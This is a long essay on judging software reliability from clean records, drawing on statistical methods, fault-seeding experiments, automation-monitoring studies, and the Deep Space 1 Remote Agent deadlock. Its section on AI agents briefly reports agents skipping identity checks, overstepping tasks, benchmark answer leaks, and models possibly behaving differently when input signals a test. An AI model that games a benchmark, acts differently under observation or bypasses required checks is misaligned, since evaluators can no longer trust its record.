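In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) prove a general version of this, in which a run with some failures can leave an assessor more confident than a run with none. But milder forms of dependence remain possible after a failure, so the system may have to run without failure for much longer before confidence recovers, and longer still if the failures were consecutive. If the assessor's initial belief in dependence was strong enough, the worst-case confidence stays at zero after a failure,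 whatever follows.

The decline doesn't happen if the system might be perfect, since a perfect system would produce a clean run of any length. If the 90% in the invented example stood for a perfect system, confidence would rise to 98.9% and stay there, because no number of successes can distinguish a perfect system from one that passes every test for a bad reason.

When a clean record is misleading, the cause is usually mundane. The tests may all be easy, or the program that checks the results may be unable to detect failures, meaning its detection sensitivity is zero.

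A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on a system's failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be perfect passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound is 0.000047. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the outcomes are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. This is a worst case, and I would not expect anyone to reject a system because it had passed too many tests. But if a faulty checker would explain the record just as well as a good system, verifying the checker is worth more than running another 100,000 tests.

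### After the first failure

Once a system has failed, a stated probability that it is perfect no longer helps. If the assessor stated no other belief, they have no basis for ruling out a system that fails almost every time, and the worst-case chance of further failure-free operation is zero, even if the system failed only once in a million uses. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as a sign that the assessor brought too little evidence. The assessor also needs grounds for believing that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect. With the three ranges of failure probability described above, one failure raises the total number of demands required from 46,861 to 52,320.

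How much clean operation is needed to make up for a failure can also depend on how detailed the record is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed log gives the type of each failure, while a coarse log gives only the total number.

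The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a chosen upper bound. As long as there are no failures to classify, the missing detail makes no difference, and both logs require exactly the same number of clean decisions.

If the monitor then fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor's confidence drops. The table shows how many further correct decisions would restore that confidence to 95%.

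| Type of failure in the log | Belief about the lowest possible failure probabilities | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | A minimum for the total, or for each type | About 10 billion |
| Recorded | At least 10^-15 for each type | About 10 trillion |
| Recorded | A minimum for the total only | No finite number is enough |

If only the total has a minimum, the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor makes only false alarms, which explains the last row. Such a monitor would never miss a danger, so in the worst case a missed danger proves that the monitor being assessed is bad, and no later success can restore confidence. With a minimum of 10^-15 for each type, a good monitor could miss a danger, though this would be extremely unlikely. Confidence can then recover, but it takes about a thousand times as long as with the coarse log.

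The assessor with less information gets the more favourable answer. The coarse log merges false alarms and missed dangers into one kind of failure, which hides the possibility that a good monitor would hardly ever produce the type that occurred. Conservative inference guarantees the worst answer only for the data and statistical model the assessor supplies, so leaving out a known detail can make the result less cautious. If the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keeping the lowest confidence.

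The infinite result depends on a very weak belief, and evidence for a minimum higher than 10^-15 would shrink the thousandfold gap. The reliability targets are also illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not translate them into accident rates for a vehicle. They assume that every failure in the log is labelled correctly. This is hard to ensure when a monitor intervenes, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe whether the original plan would have caused a crash. Analysts have to simulate the outcome, and the simulation may be wrong. Even an operator with a perfect record should log enough data, before any failure happens, to classify the first one.

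### Expanding in stages

Only large-scale operation can settle how safe a new system is, but its makers need some assurance of safety before they can justify operating it at that scale. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this circular problem for driverless cars.

The usual solution is to start with a limited amount of operation, which limited confidence can justify, and to allow more as the record of safe operation grows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, the assessor calculates a confidence horizon, which is the amount of further operation for which the risk of a mishap stays within an agreed limit.

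Under the worst-case formula, if the probability of perfection is 90% and the operator wants a 99% chance of no mishap, the horizon is about 29% of the exposure so far. If the probability of perfection is 50%, the horizon is less than 4%. Each stage completed without a mishap lengthens the record, so the next stage can be longer. But a growing fleet accumulates exposure faster, so the horizon covers less calendar time than it would for a fleet of constant size.

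Suppose someone gave a 90% probability that Aurora's software has no fault that could cause a counted collision. I think that is much higher than anyone could justify for software this complex. After 440,000 clean miles, the horizon would be about 129,000 miles, which the 200 trucks Aurora hopes to have would together drive in little more than a day. If the probability were 50%, they would reach the horizon in under four hours. Expanding the fleet in many small steps avoids this problem, because the early steps add to the record before most of the trucks arrive.

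Aircraft makers face a larger gap between tests and use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that a new aircraft type might complete about 1,000 test flights before approval and hundreds of millions over its lifetime. The test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they might support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. The record from those months could then support a prediction for the next six, with a larger fleet.

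The first stage is the riskiest, and its risk depends mainly on the chance that the original safety case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the example of a system that its assessors are 99% sure fails at most once in a billion missions. If they are wrong, it might fail once in 1,000. The risk on the next mission is then up to

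0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

This is 10,000 times the risk in the safety case, and showing a lower failure rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change it. Clean operation reduces the figure slowly. With 80% initial confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000, the worst-case risk falls to one in 10,000 only after 1,000 clean missions.

Staging limits how many people are exposed while there is little evidence, but someone still has to bear the initial risk. It also requires a stable system and stable conditions. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars for millions of ordinary buyers with mine trucks or self-driving metro trains, where simpler surroundings and slower changes make development and assessment easier.

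### Carrying a record over to a new version

After each software update, an assessor can restart the mileage count, or keep the old miles if an analysis shows that the update does not affect them. Zhao and colleagues offer a middle way, which depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

In the example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many fatality-free miles version B needs to reach the same confidence.

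| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of one in a hundred, B needs more than a quarter of the original mileage. With a doubt of one in five, B needs more miles than A did from the start. This looks absurd, but it happens because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A met its very strict target, and has no such confidence in B, only an 80% belief about how B compares with A. If the developers can make the same case for B's design that they made for A's, it is better to assess B on its own, which requires 69 million miles.

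A longer clean record for version A reduces the miles that version B needs only up to a point, after which it increases them. The worst case includes a small chance that A was almost perfect and the update made B worse than a human driver. If A's clean run becomes extremely long, that chance grows relative to the others, because such a run is more likely if A was almost perfect than if it merely met its target.

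The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city. It then depends on how confident the assessor is that the new roads are no harder than the old ones. An operator that has just expanded into an area with heavier rain would struggle to justify 99% confidence.

### The objection that the answer depends on the prior

The obvious complaint about all of this is that the conclusion depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. It certainly does. Take Aurora's 440,000 miles and the human rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. Suppose an assessor's only belief is some degree of confidence that the trucks' rate of counted collisions is at most a hundredth of that. In the worst case, the record moves the confidence that they are no worse than human drivers as follows:

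- from 90% to 95%
- from 50% to 70%
- from 10% to 20%

The same record multiplies the odds by about 2.3 in each case. A supporter and a sceptic of the company could both do this calculation correctly and still disagree almost as much as before.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the problem is worse for ordinary Bayesian methods, where the analyst must choose a complete prior, often for mathematical convenience. When there are few or no failures, the hidden assumptions in that choice can determine the result. Conservative inference reduces them to one or two stated numbers that a critic can challenge. The rule of three needs no prior, but it gives no probability that the system is safe, and anyone deciding whether to use the system needs some idea of how likely that is.

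I find this reply convincing as a defence of the method, but an assessor still needs a source for the numbers. A good one would be the record of how many similar systems passed the same checks and later turned out to have dangerous faults. Bertolino and Strigini saw no special difficulty in the statistics, but complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting the data. Strigini and Povyakalo add that even a product with decades of clean service may contain a fault that hasn't appeared yet, so the history can show only that earlier products were perfect or nearly so.

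Until such data exist, an assessor can at least repeat the calculation with a range of starting beliefs and publish all the results. If a starting confidence of 50% is enough to support the claim, the record supplies much of the evidence. If the claim needs a starting confidence of 90%, most of the evidence comes from the system's development and verification, so a regulator should examine those.

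## Controlled experiments on finding faults, repeating tasks and watching automation

Nobody can look up how many faults a real system has, or how many of its failures went unrecorded. In a controlled experiment, researchers know at least part of the answer because they planted the faults or decided when the automation would fail. They can then measure how much a test or a human monitor misses.

### Planted bugs in a Mars rover program

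*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, describes how four two-person teams searched a rover's control program for bugs, each with a different method. The rover, K9, is an experimental vehicle at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its control program, the Rover Executive, takes a plan, such as two drives with time limits, and commands the rover to carry it out. The program runs several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time, so its behavior can depend on small differences in timing.

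The researchers took 12 bugs that the developers had fixed earlier, according to the program's change log, and put them back. They used one as an example in training, and another turned out to be unreachable. The other ten were:

- four deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever
- one data race, in which threads use the same variable at once and the result depends on which gets there first
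- five plan bugs, in which the program carries out certain plans wrongly

The teams received three successive versions of the program, each with seven known bugs, and had 16 working hours for each version. Three of the teams worked on the same Java translation of about 7,300 lines.

The testing team ran the program on plans that looked likely to cause trouble and checked the output. The runtime analysis team also ran it, but with tools that examine what happens inside a run. One of these tools records the order in which threads take locks, which give a thread exclusive use of some resource. If one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, they could block each other in another run, and the tool reports this even if the current run went well. The model checking team used a program that systematically explores the different orders in which the threads can take turns.

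| Planted bug | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found early | Found early | Found early |
| Subtle deadlock, in version 2 only | Missed | Found early | Found early |
| Most complex deadlock, in version 3 only | Missed | Missed (the tool can't detect this kind) | Found |
| Data race, in all three versions | Missed | Found in every version | Found in version 3 |

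The data race was present throughout the testers' 48 hours. They expected timing bugs and ran the program on two operating systems to provoke them. But their method had almost no chance of detecting this fault, so another 48 hours would probably have made no difference. The runtime analysis team found the race in every version, using a tool that can detect a race even when it does no damage during the run. A successful run can therefore contain direct evidence of a latent fault, which is lost if the operator records only the outcome.

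Runtime analysis did best on plan bugs. The testers set out to write malformed plans but did not work through the combinations systematically, and so missed both bugs that such plans trigger. The model checkers found few plan bugs early on because they kept the plan fixed and varied the search. An error in a plan generator supplied by the researchers also hid one bug from the model checkers until the last version.

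The fourth team used static analysis, which examines source code without running it. This team worked on a different translation and looked for different errors, so Brat and colleagues do not compare its results with the others. The tool produced so many warnings that the team overlooked some obvious errors among them. But sorting through the warnings made the team's two members read the code closely, and they noticed four errors that the tool was not designed to find.

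The teams also reported 18 bugs that nobody had planted or known about, 3 of them deadlocks and 15 plan bugs. The testers found two of the deadlocks by changing thread priorities and inserting pauses. The researchers had not expected any unknown bugs. They could not always tell whether two reports described the same bug, and they left all 18 out of the comparison.

The experiment is small, and Brat and colleagues say it supports no statistically valid conclusions. They assigned each person to the method that person knew best, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the skill of two individuals. Somebody had already caught the planted bugs once, so they were probably easier than average to find by ordinary testing, which makes the testing team's poor result more striking.

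A team can also use planted faults to estimate how many faults remain, a method that Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s. If the team finds 8 of 10 planted faults, it has presumably found about 80% of the original ones too. If it has found 12 original faults, there were about 15 to begin with and about three are left. This assumes that the original faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, but they are often harder to find.

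Two independent searches can also be used to estimate the total number of faults, without planting any. If one team finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 2 are common to both, the second team has found a fifth of the first team's faults. Assuming it found about the same share of all faults, the total is about 10 × 8 / 2 = 40. In the rover experiment, testing and runtime analysis found largely different unknown bugs, which by this logic suggests that many more remained. Brat and colleagues suspect instead that the observers failed to recognize the same bug in two different reports.

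### Programs written separately that fail together

Having several programs do the same job and comparing their answers can also expose hidden failures. A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong. With three programs, the system can also follow the majority. Neither method works when the programs make the same mistake on the same input.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate how much the reliability of a system that takes a majority vote among programs depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each run once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong at the same time is about 3 × 10^-12, and the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If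 they always fail together, voting doesn't help, and the chance of a system failure in an hour is 0.36%, more than 300,000 times higher.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

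Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Separate authors can produce shared failures without any contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer writes a program that fails on input x. A random program then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail with probability

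E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs in this model fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose that one input in 1,000 is difficult and half of all programs get it wrong, while every program handles the rest correctly. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000 on average. Two programs would fail together on one input in 4,000, rather than the one in 4 million expected if their failures were independent.

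Several versions of a program can still be much more reliable together than one alone. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average group of three with majority voting failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one. An assessor who multiplied the programs' individual failure rates would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

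Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues, who had developed the multiversion method at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment's programmers were inexperienced, that its acceptance test was weak, and that a disciplined development process would have removed many of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether failures are independent and had never claimed that multiple versions are useless.

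The figure of 1,255 comes from one small program written by students, and professional teams might share fewer faults. But multiplying failure rates requires evidence that the failures are independent, and separate authorship alone doesn't provide it.

Two copies of one program cannot be assumed to fail independently. If the program is deterministic, both copies give the same wrong answer to the same input, so their agreement is no evidence against a shared fault. One copy is therefore a poor check on another's work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents.

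### AI agents given the same task again

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Unlike most conventional software, it can succeed at a task and then fail at exactly the same task. A single success is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a conventional program.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. They first released the paper in February, and the final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other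 researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

They measured four properties separately from average success:

- *Consistency* is how similar repeated runs of a task are. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half of the time. Other scores compare the actions it took and the resources it used.
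- *Robustness* is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence, which it gives on a scale from 0 to 100 after finishing, matches its actual success.
- *Safety* depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do, as judged by another language model that reads the log.

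Two very different agents can have the same average success rate. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time, but one always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any attempt. An operator can learn which tasks the first agent can't do and give them to someone else, but can't do this for the second agent. Even if the second agent has just completed a task, it has only a 33% chance of succeeding on all of the next five attempts at the same task.

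The table compares three models on the airline tasks, using detailed scores that Princeton University publishes on the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The row for mixed outcomes is inferred from the other scores.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
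| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed outcomes, out of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure | 41% | 57% | 72% |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

The paper describes five runs of each task, but these scores fit three runs of each. For instance, a success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) would give it.

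Average success rose by 19 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but the number of tasks with mixed outcomes fell only from six to five. Claude 3 Haiku is almost as consistent as the others because it fails most tasks every time. A high consistency score is therefore a good sign only if the success rate is also high.

The scores also imply that if GPT-5.5 has just completed one of these airline tasks, there is about an 8% chance that it would fail on a second attempt. GPT-5.5 had mixed outcomes over three runs on 5 of the 26 tasks. In each of those tasks, a third of the ordered pairs of runs are a success followed by a failure, so such pairs make up 5/26 × 1/3, or 6.4%, of all pairs. Dividing by the success rate of 79.5% gives 8%.

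On GAIA, a success is more likely to be followed by a failure on the same question. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives what appears to be its GAIA success rate, 62.8%, and the model's average scores imply an outcome consistency of about 0.59 there. With those figures, the chance would be at least one in five.

An operator also cannot rely on an agent to flag its own failures. If an agent's stated confidence carried no information, a success would have higher confidence than a failure half of the time. GPT-5.2 does barely better than that, and Claude 3 Haiku does worse. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at recognizing which particular answers are wrong.

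Some tasks also count as successes even though the agent broke a rule. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking number. If the caller is the real customer, the outcome is fine and the task counts as a success. But a fraudster who guessed a booking number could get the booking changed the same way.

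Their main conclusion is that two years of progress have brought only small improvements in reliability. This depends somewhat on how they built the overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Twelve of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so a third of the overall score has little room to improve. The separate measures are more informative, showing clear progress in calibration and rule-following but much less in consistency.

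The Princeton page describes several faults in the measuring process. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a zero to every task whose runs did not all end the same way, so the scores published in February were too low. An audit of the GAIA setup later found that agents could get the correct answers from a file stored next to the task or from online copies of the benchmark. File paths also contained the benchmark's name, and a model may behave differently in ordinary use than when its input suggests a test. Other errors hurt the agents' results, such as a missing software component that made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail.

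The answer leaks matter most for anyone who wants to rely on a clean record, because an agent that looks up every answer would succeed at every task on every run, and more runs would only make its record look stronger.

The results also come from only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. The researchers set the models' randomness to the minimum wherever they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

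Evidence on later models also shows that average ability can rise while reliability falls. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor on a panel of business workflows, while all 11 other upgrades within a model family did better. In about two-thirds of the regressions, the agent wrote a wrong value or did more than it should have, for example by opening a duplicate ticket. Checking only that the requested ticket existed would have missed the duplicate. Toloka, which sells AI data and evaluation services, could not rule out that the service had changed between its two rounds of measurement. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall.

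### People who monitor reliable automation

Many automated systems have a person who is supposed to notice when they fail. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people do this.

Participants used a simple computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and the automation corrected either 14 of them (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%).

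For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at one of these two levels throughout. For the others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught only about 33% of the automation's failures, compared with about 82% for those with varying reliability. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that people with automation of constant reliability knew how to spot a failure but gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

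Even the more reliable automation missed one malfunction in eight, so the experiment directly shows the effect of constant reliability, not of perfection. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that came closer to a clean record, failing only once. People were more likely to miss that failure if they had several tasks, or if it came late in the session rather than early. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored automation less well as it became more reliable.

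In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. Most of the evidence still comes from simulations lasting minutes or hours. Professionals who monitor a system for years may learn better habits or become even less attentive.

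Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, so it is sensible to look less often at an instrument that is almost always right. Someone who does this will miss some failures without being careless. To show complacency, researchers would have to compare how often people look with how often they ought to look, not just count missed failures.

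The objection is a good one, but it makes the problem harder to solve. Better discipline would help if the operators were careless, but if they are dividing their attention sensibly, the missed failures are a predictable result of having one person watch a reliable system while doing other work.

### Near misses that people judge as successes

People who notice that something went wrong may still not treat it as a failure. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

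In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had made some questionable decisions, such as skipping a review because time was short. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or had a near miss, in which a serious problem occurred but by luck did no harm. Participants judged the manager more harshly after the failure, but rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success.

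The near miss should have counted against the manager, because it showed that the problem was real. The participants seem to have judged the decisions by their outcome, which depended on luck.

In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm might be coming. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. They were more willing to drive than the others, even though everyone had the same figures for the risk of a storm and the damage it could do. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made the same probability feel less dangerous.

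Taking comfort from a near miss is sometimes justified. If a truck drifts out of its lane and a backup system steers it back, the event is evidence that the backup works. But if the truck avoids a crash only because the next lane happens to be empty, the lack of a crash isn't evidence that the truck is safe. An operator has to know why there was no harm before counting the event for or against the system.

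Later work showed that the description of the event also matters. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more willing to take risks when a near miss was described as a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious when it was described as a disaster that almost happened. What staff learn from a near miss could therefore depend on whether their company's incident form includes the question "Was there any damage?" or "What would have happened if another car had been there?"

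### How a clean record makes the next failure harder to notice

Suppose a system has worked well for a long time. The people who monitor it turn their attention to other tasks and catch fewer of its failures. They treat the harmless failures they do see as routine and may not report them. The record therefore stays clean for longer, which gives everyone another reason to trust the system and watch it less.

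This can make the combination of a person and a machine less safe even while the machine improves. The detection rates of 82% and 33% from the 1993 experiment can only illustrate the effect, because they compare variable with constant automation, not short with long clean records. At those rates, attentive monitors leave 18% of the machine's failures uncorrected, and inattentive ones leave 67%. If the machine's failure rate halves while its monitors become inattentive, the number of uncorrected failures almost doubles. The failure rate would have to fall by 73% to keep that number constant.

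Lower sensitivity also weakens the statistical evidence. Corrected for missed failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.7/n after n clean miles at a sensitivity of 82%, and 9.1/n at 33%. A fleet with inattentive monitors therefore needs about two and a half times as many clean miles to support the same bound. An auditor who measured sensitivity in the first month and assumed it stayed the same would overstate the evidence from every later month.

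People in the experiments monitored automation better when its reliability varied, so occasional failures seem to keep them alert. An operator may therefore be able to partly remedy poor monitoring by planting harmless test events in a live system. This would also show how many of the events its staff and software catch.

Unlike Parasuraman's participants who had several tasks, the observers in Aurora's trucks presumably have little to do except watch. People with only one task monitored very well in the 1993 experiment, but those sessions lasted half an hour, and the automation failed at least twice in every ten minutes. An observer may make the 600-mile run from Fort Worth to El Paso many times before the truck does anything wrong.

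## Case reports from spaceflight

When a spacecraft fails, engineers usually have its telemetry, its source code and a strong reason to find the cause. Their reports can trace a fault through the tests and earlier flights in which it did no harm, and explain how a faulty system built up a clean record.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. Remote Agent received goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids, and worked out the commands on board. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a third program that diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

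The team had tested the software heavily. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists 269 tests of the planner and more than 300 tests on simple simulators, and the team repeated both sets for six releases. Testbeds that closely resembled the spacecraft were scarce and could not run faster than real time, and on one of them the team completed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore used these testbeds mainly to test the flight as planned, and tested unusual situations on the simulators. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the fault that later stopped Remote Agent did not appear in over 300 hours of system-level testing.

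Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop thrusting. Its executive was stuck. The spacecraft was in no danger, and controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command. The team collected data, ended the experiment and found the cause that afternoon.

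Two threads in the executive depended on signals from each other. Each ran a loop in which it waited for the other's signal and then sent one back. Because a signal could arrive while a thread was still busy, the thread first compared the current count of signals with the count it had saved earlier, and skipped the wait if the count had gone up. This works unless a signal comes at exactly the wrong moment:

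1. Thread A compares the two counts. They are equal, so its next step is to wait.
2. Before A takes that step, the computer switches to thread B, which sends its signal. The count goes up, but A is not waiting yet, so the signal has nothing to wake.
3. The computer switches back to A, which starts waiting for a signal that has already come.
4. B waits for A's reply. A would send it only after waking up, so both threads wait forever.

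The fix is to make the comparison and the start of the wait a single step, called a critical section, that the other thread cannot interrupt.

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the threads had gone through this race condition thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Testers do not control when the computer switches between threads. The timing depends on the hardware and on what else is running, so thousands of runs on the same equipment may repeat a few harmless sequences of events and never produce the harmful one.

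### What 300 clean hours were worth

By the rule of three, 300 hours without this failure leave an upper bound of 3/300, or one failure per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/100)

This is 21% for 24 hours and 38% for the 48 hours that NASA had planned. A deadlock on the first day was therefore compatible with the test results, even if conditions in flight had exactly matched those in the tests.

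While the planner was working on its first plan in flight, the team saw that its search was taking a different path from the one in ground tests. The cause was a file of asteroid targets, which differed between the spacecraft and the testbed. The planner still produced a correct plan, and Nayak and colleagues count this as evidence that it was robust. That is a fair conclusion about the planner, but the episode also showed that the testbed differed from the spacecraft in a way nobody had noticed.

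The team also flew with faults it knew about. From January 1999, a board had to approve every change, because each repair altered software that had passed its tests and there was little time to repeat them. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. The team often planned the flight to avoid a fault instead of fixing it. This is sensible for a two-day experiment, but the record is evidence only about the situations the team allowed, so an auditor would need a list of those it avoided.

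After the deadlock, engineers wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had had too little testing. The project went ahead with a six-hour run on the Friday, judging from experience on the ground that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. One failure in about 320 hours of testing and flight combined suggests a 2% chance of another in six hours, but one failure in the 20 hours of flight alone suggests 26%. The lower figure relied on ground tests that had just proved a poor guide to the flight. The stakes were low, though, because a stuck executive did not endanger the spacecraft and the team had prepared a procedure for a second deadlock.

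The deadlock did not recur, but a message about the ion engine's state was lost. Remote Agent finished the run with wrong information about the engine, though the error happened to do no harm.

Nayak and colleagues report that Remote Agent achieved 100% of its validation objectives. The figure is accurate because the objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, and Remote Agent demonstrated all of them. The paper describes both problems openly, but a reader who saw only the 100% figure would not guess that the software had locked up within a day.

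### The same mistake, two years earlier

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues had examined part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN, which searches the possible thread orders, so finding the harmful one doesn't depend on it occurring by chance. They first had to translate about 3,000 lines of the program by hand into a simplified 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. Each search then took at most about 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states of the model.

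The 1997 check of Remote Agent found five errors. In one of them, a thread checked for new events, found none, and went to sleep just after one had arrived. The same mistake in a different part of the program later stopped Remote Agent in flight. The check could not have caught that later error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Nobody extended the check to the new code because its purpose was to evaluate the method, not to approve the software. If the team had searched all later code for the known pattern, it might have found the error before launch.

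After the flight, the researchers tested whether they could find the fault without being told where it was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group received these lines on Saturday afternoon, without any hint about the error, and by Sunday morning had found the deadlock with a model checker.

The researchers were impressively fast, but they already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997. Their work that weekend therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that a routine check of the whole program would have found the fault.

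A model checker can also give a clean result for a faulty program. Havelund and colleagues did not prove that their simplified 1997 model kept every error in the real program, and they limited the number of tasks in the model to keep the search short. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, adds that someone has to state formally what the program should do, and that statement can be wrong. A complete search is often impossible for large programs. An incomplete search can find faults but, like testing, cannot show that there are none.

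### Ariane 501

Remote Agent's fault caused a failure only when the timing was unlucky. The fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996, would have caused a failure on any flight with that trajectory, but was harmless on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

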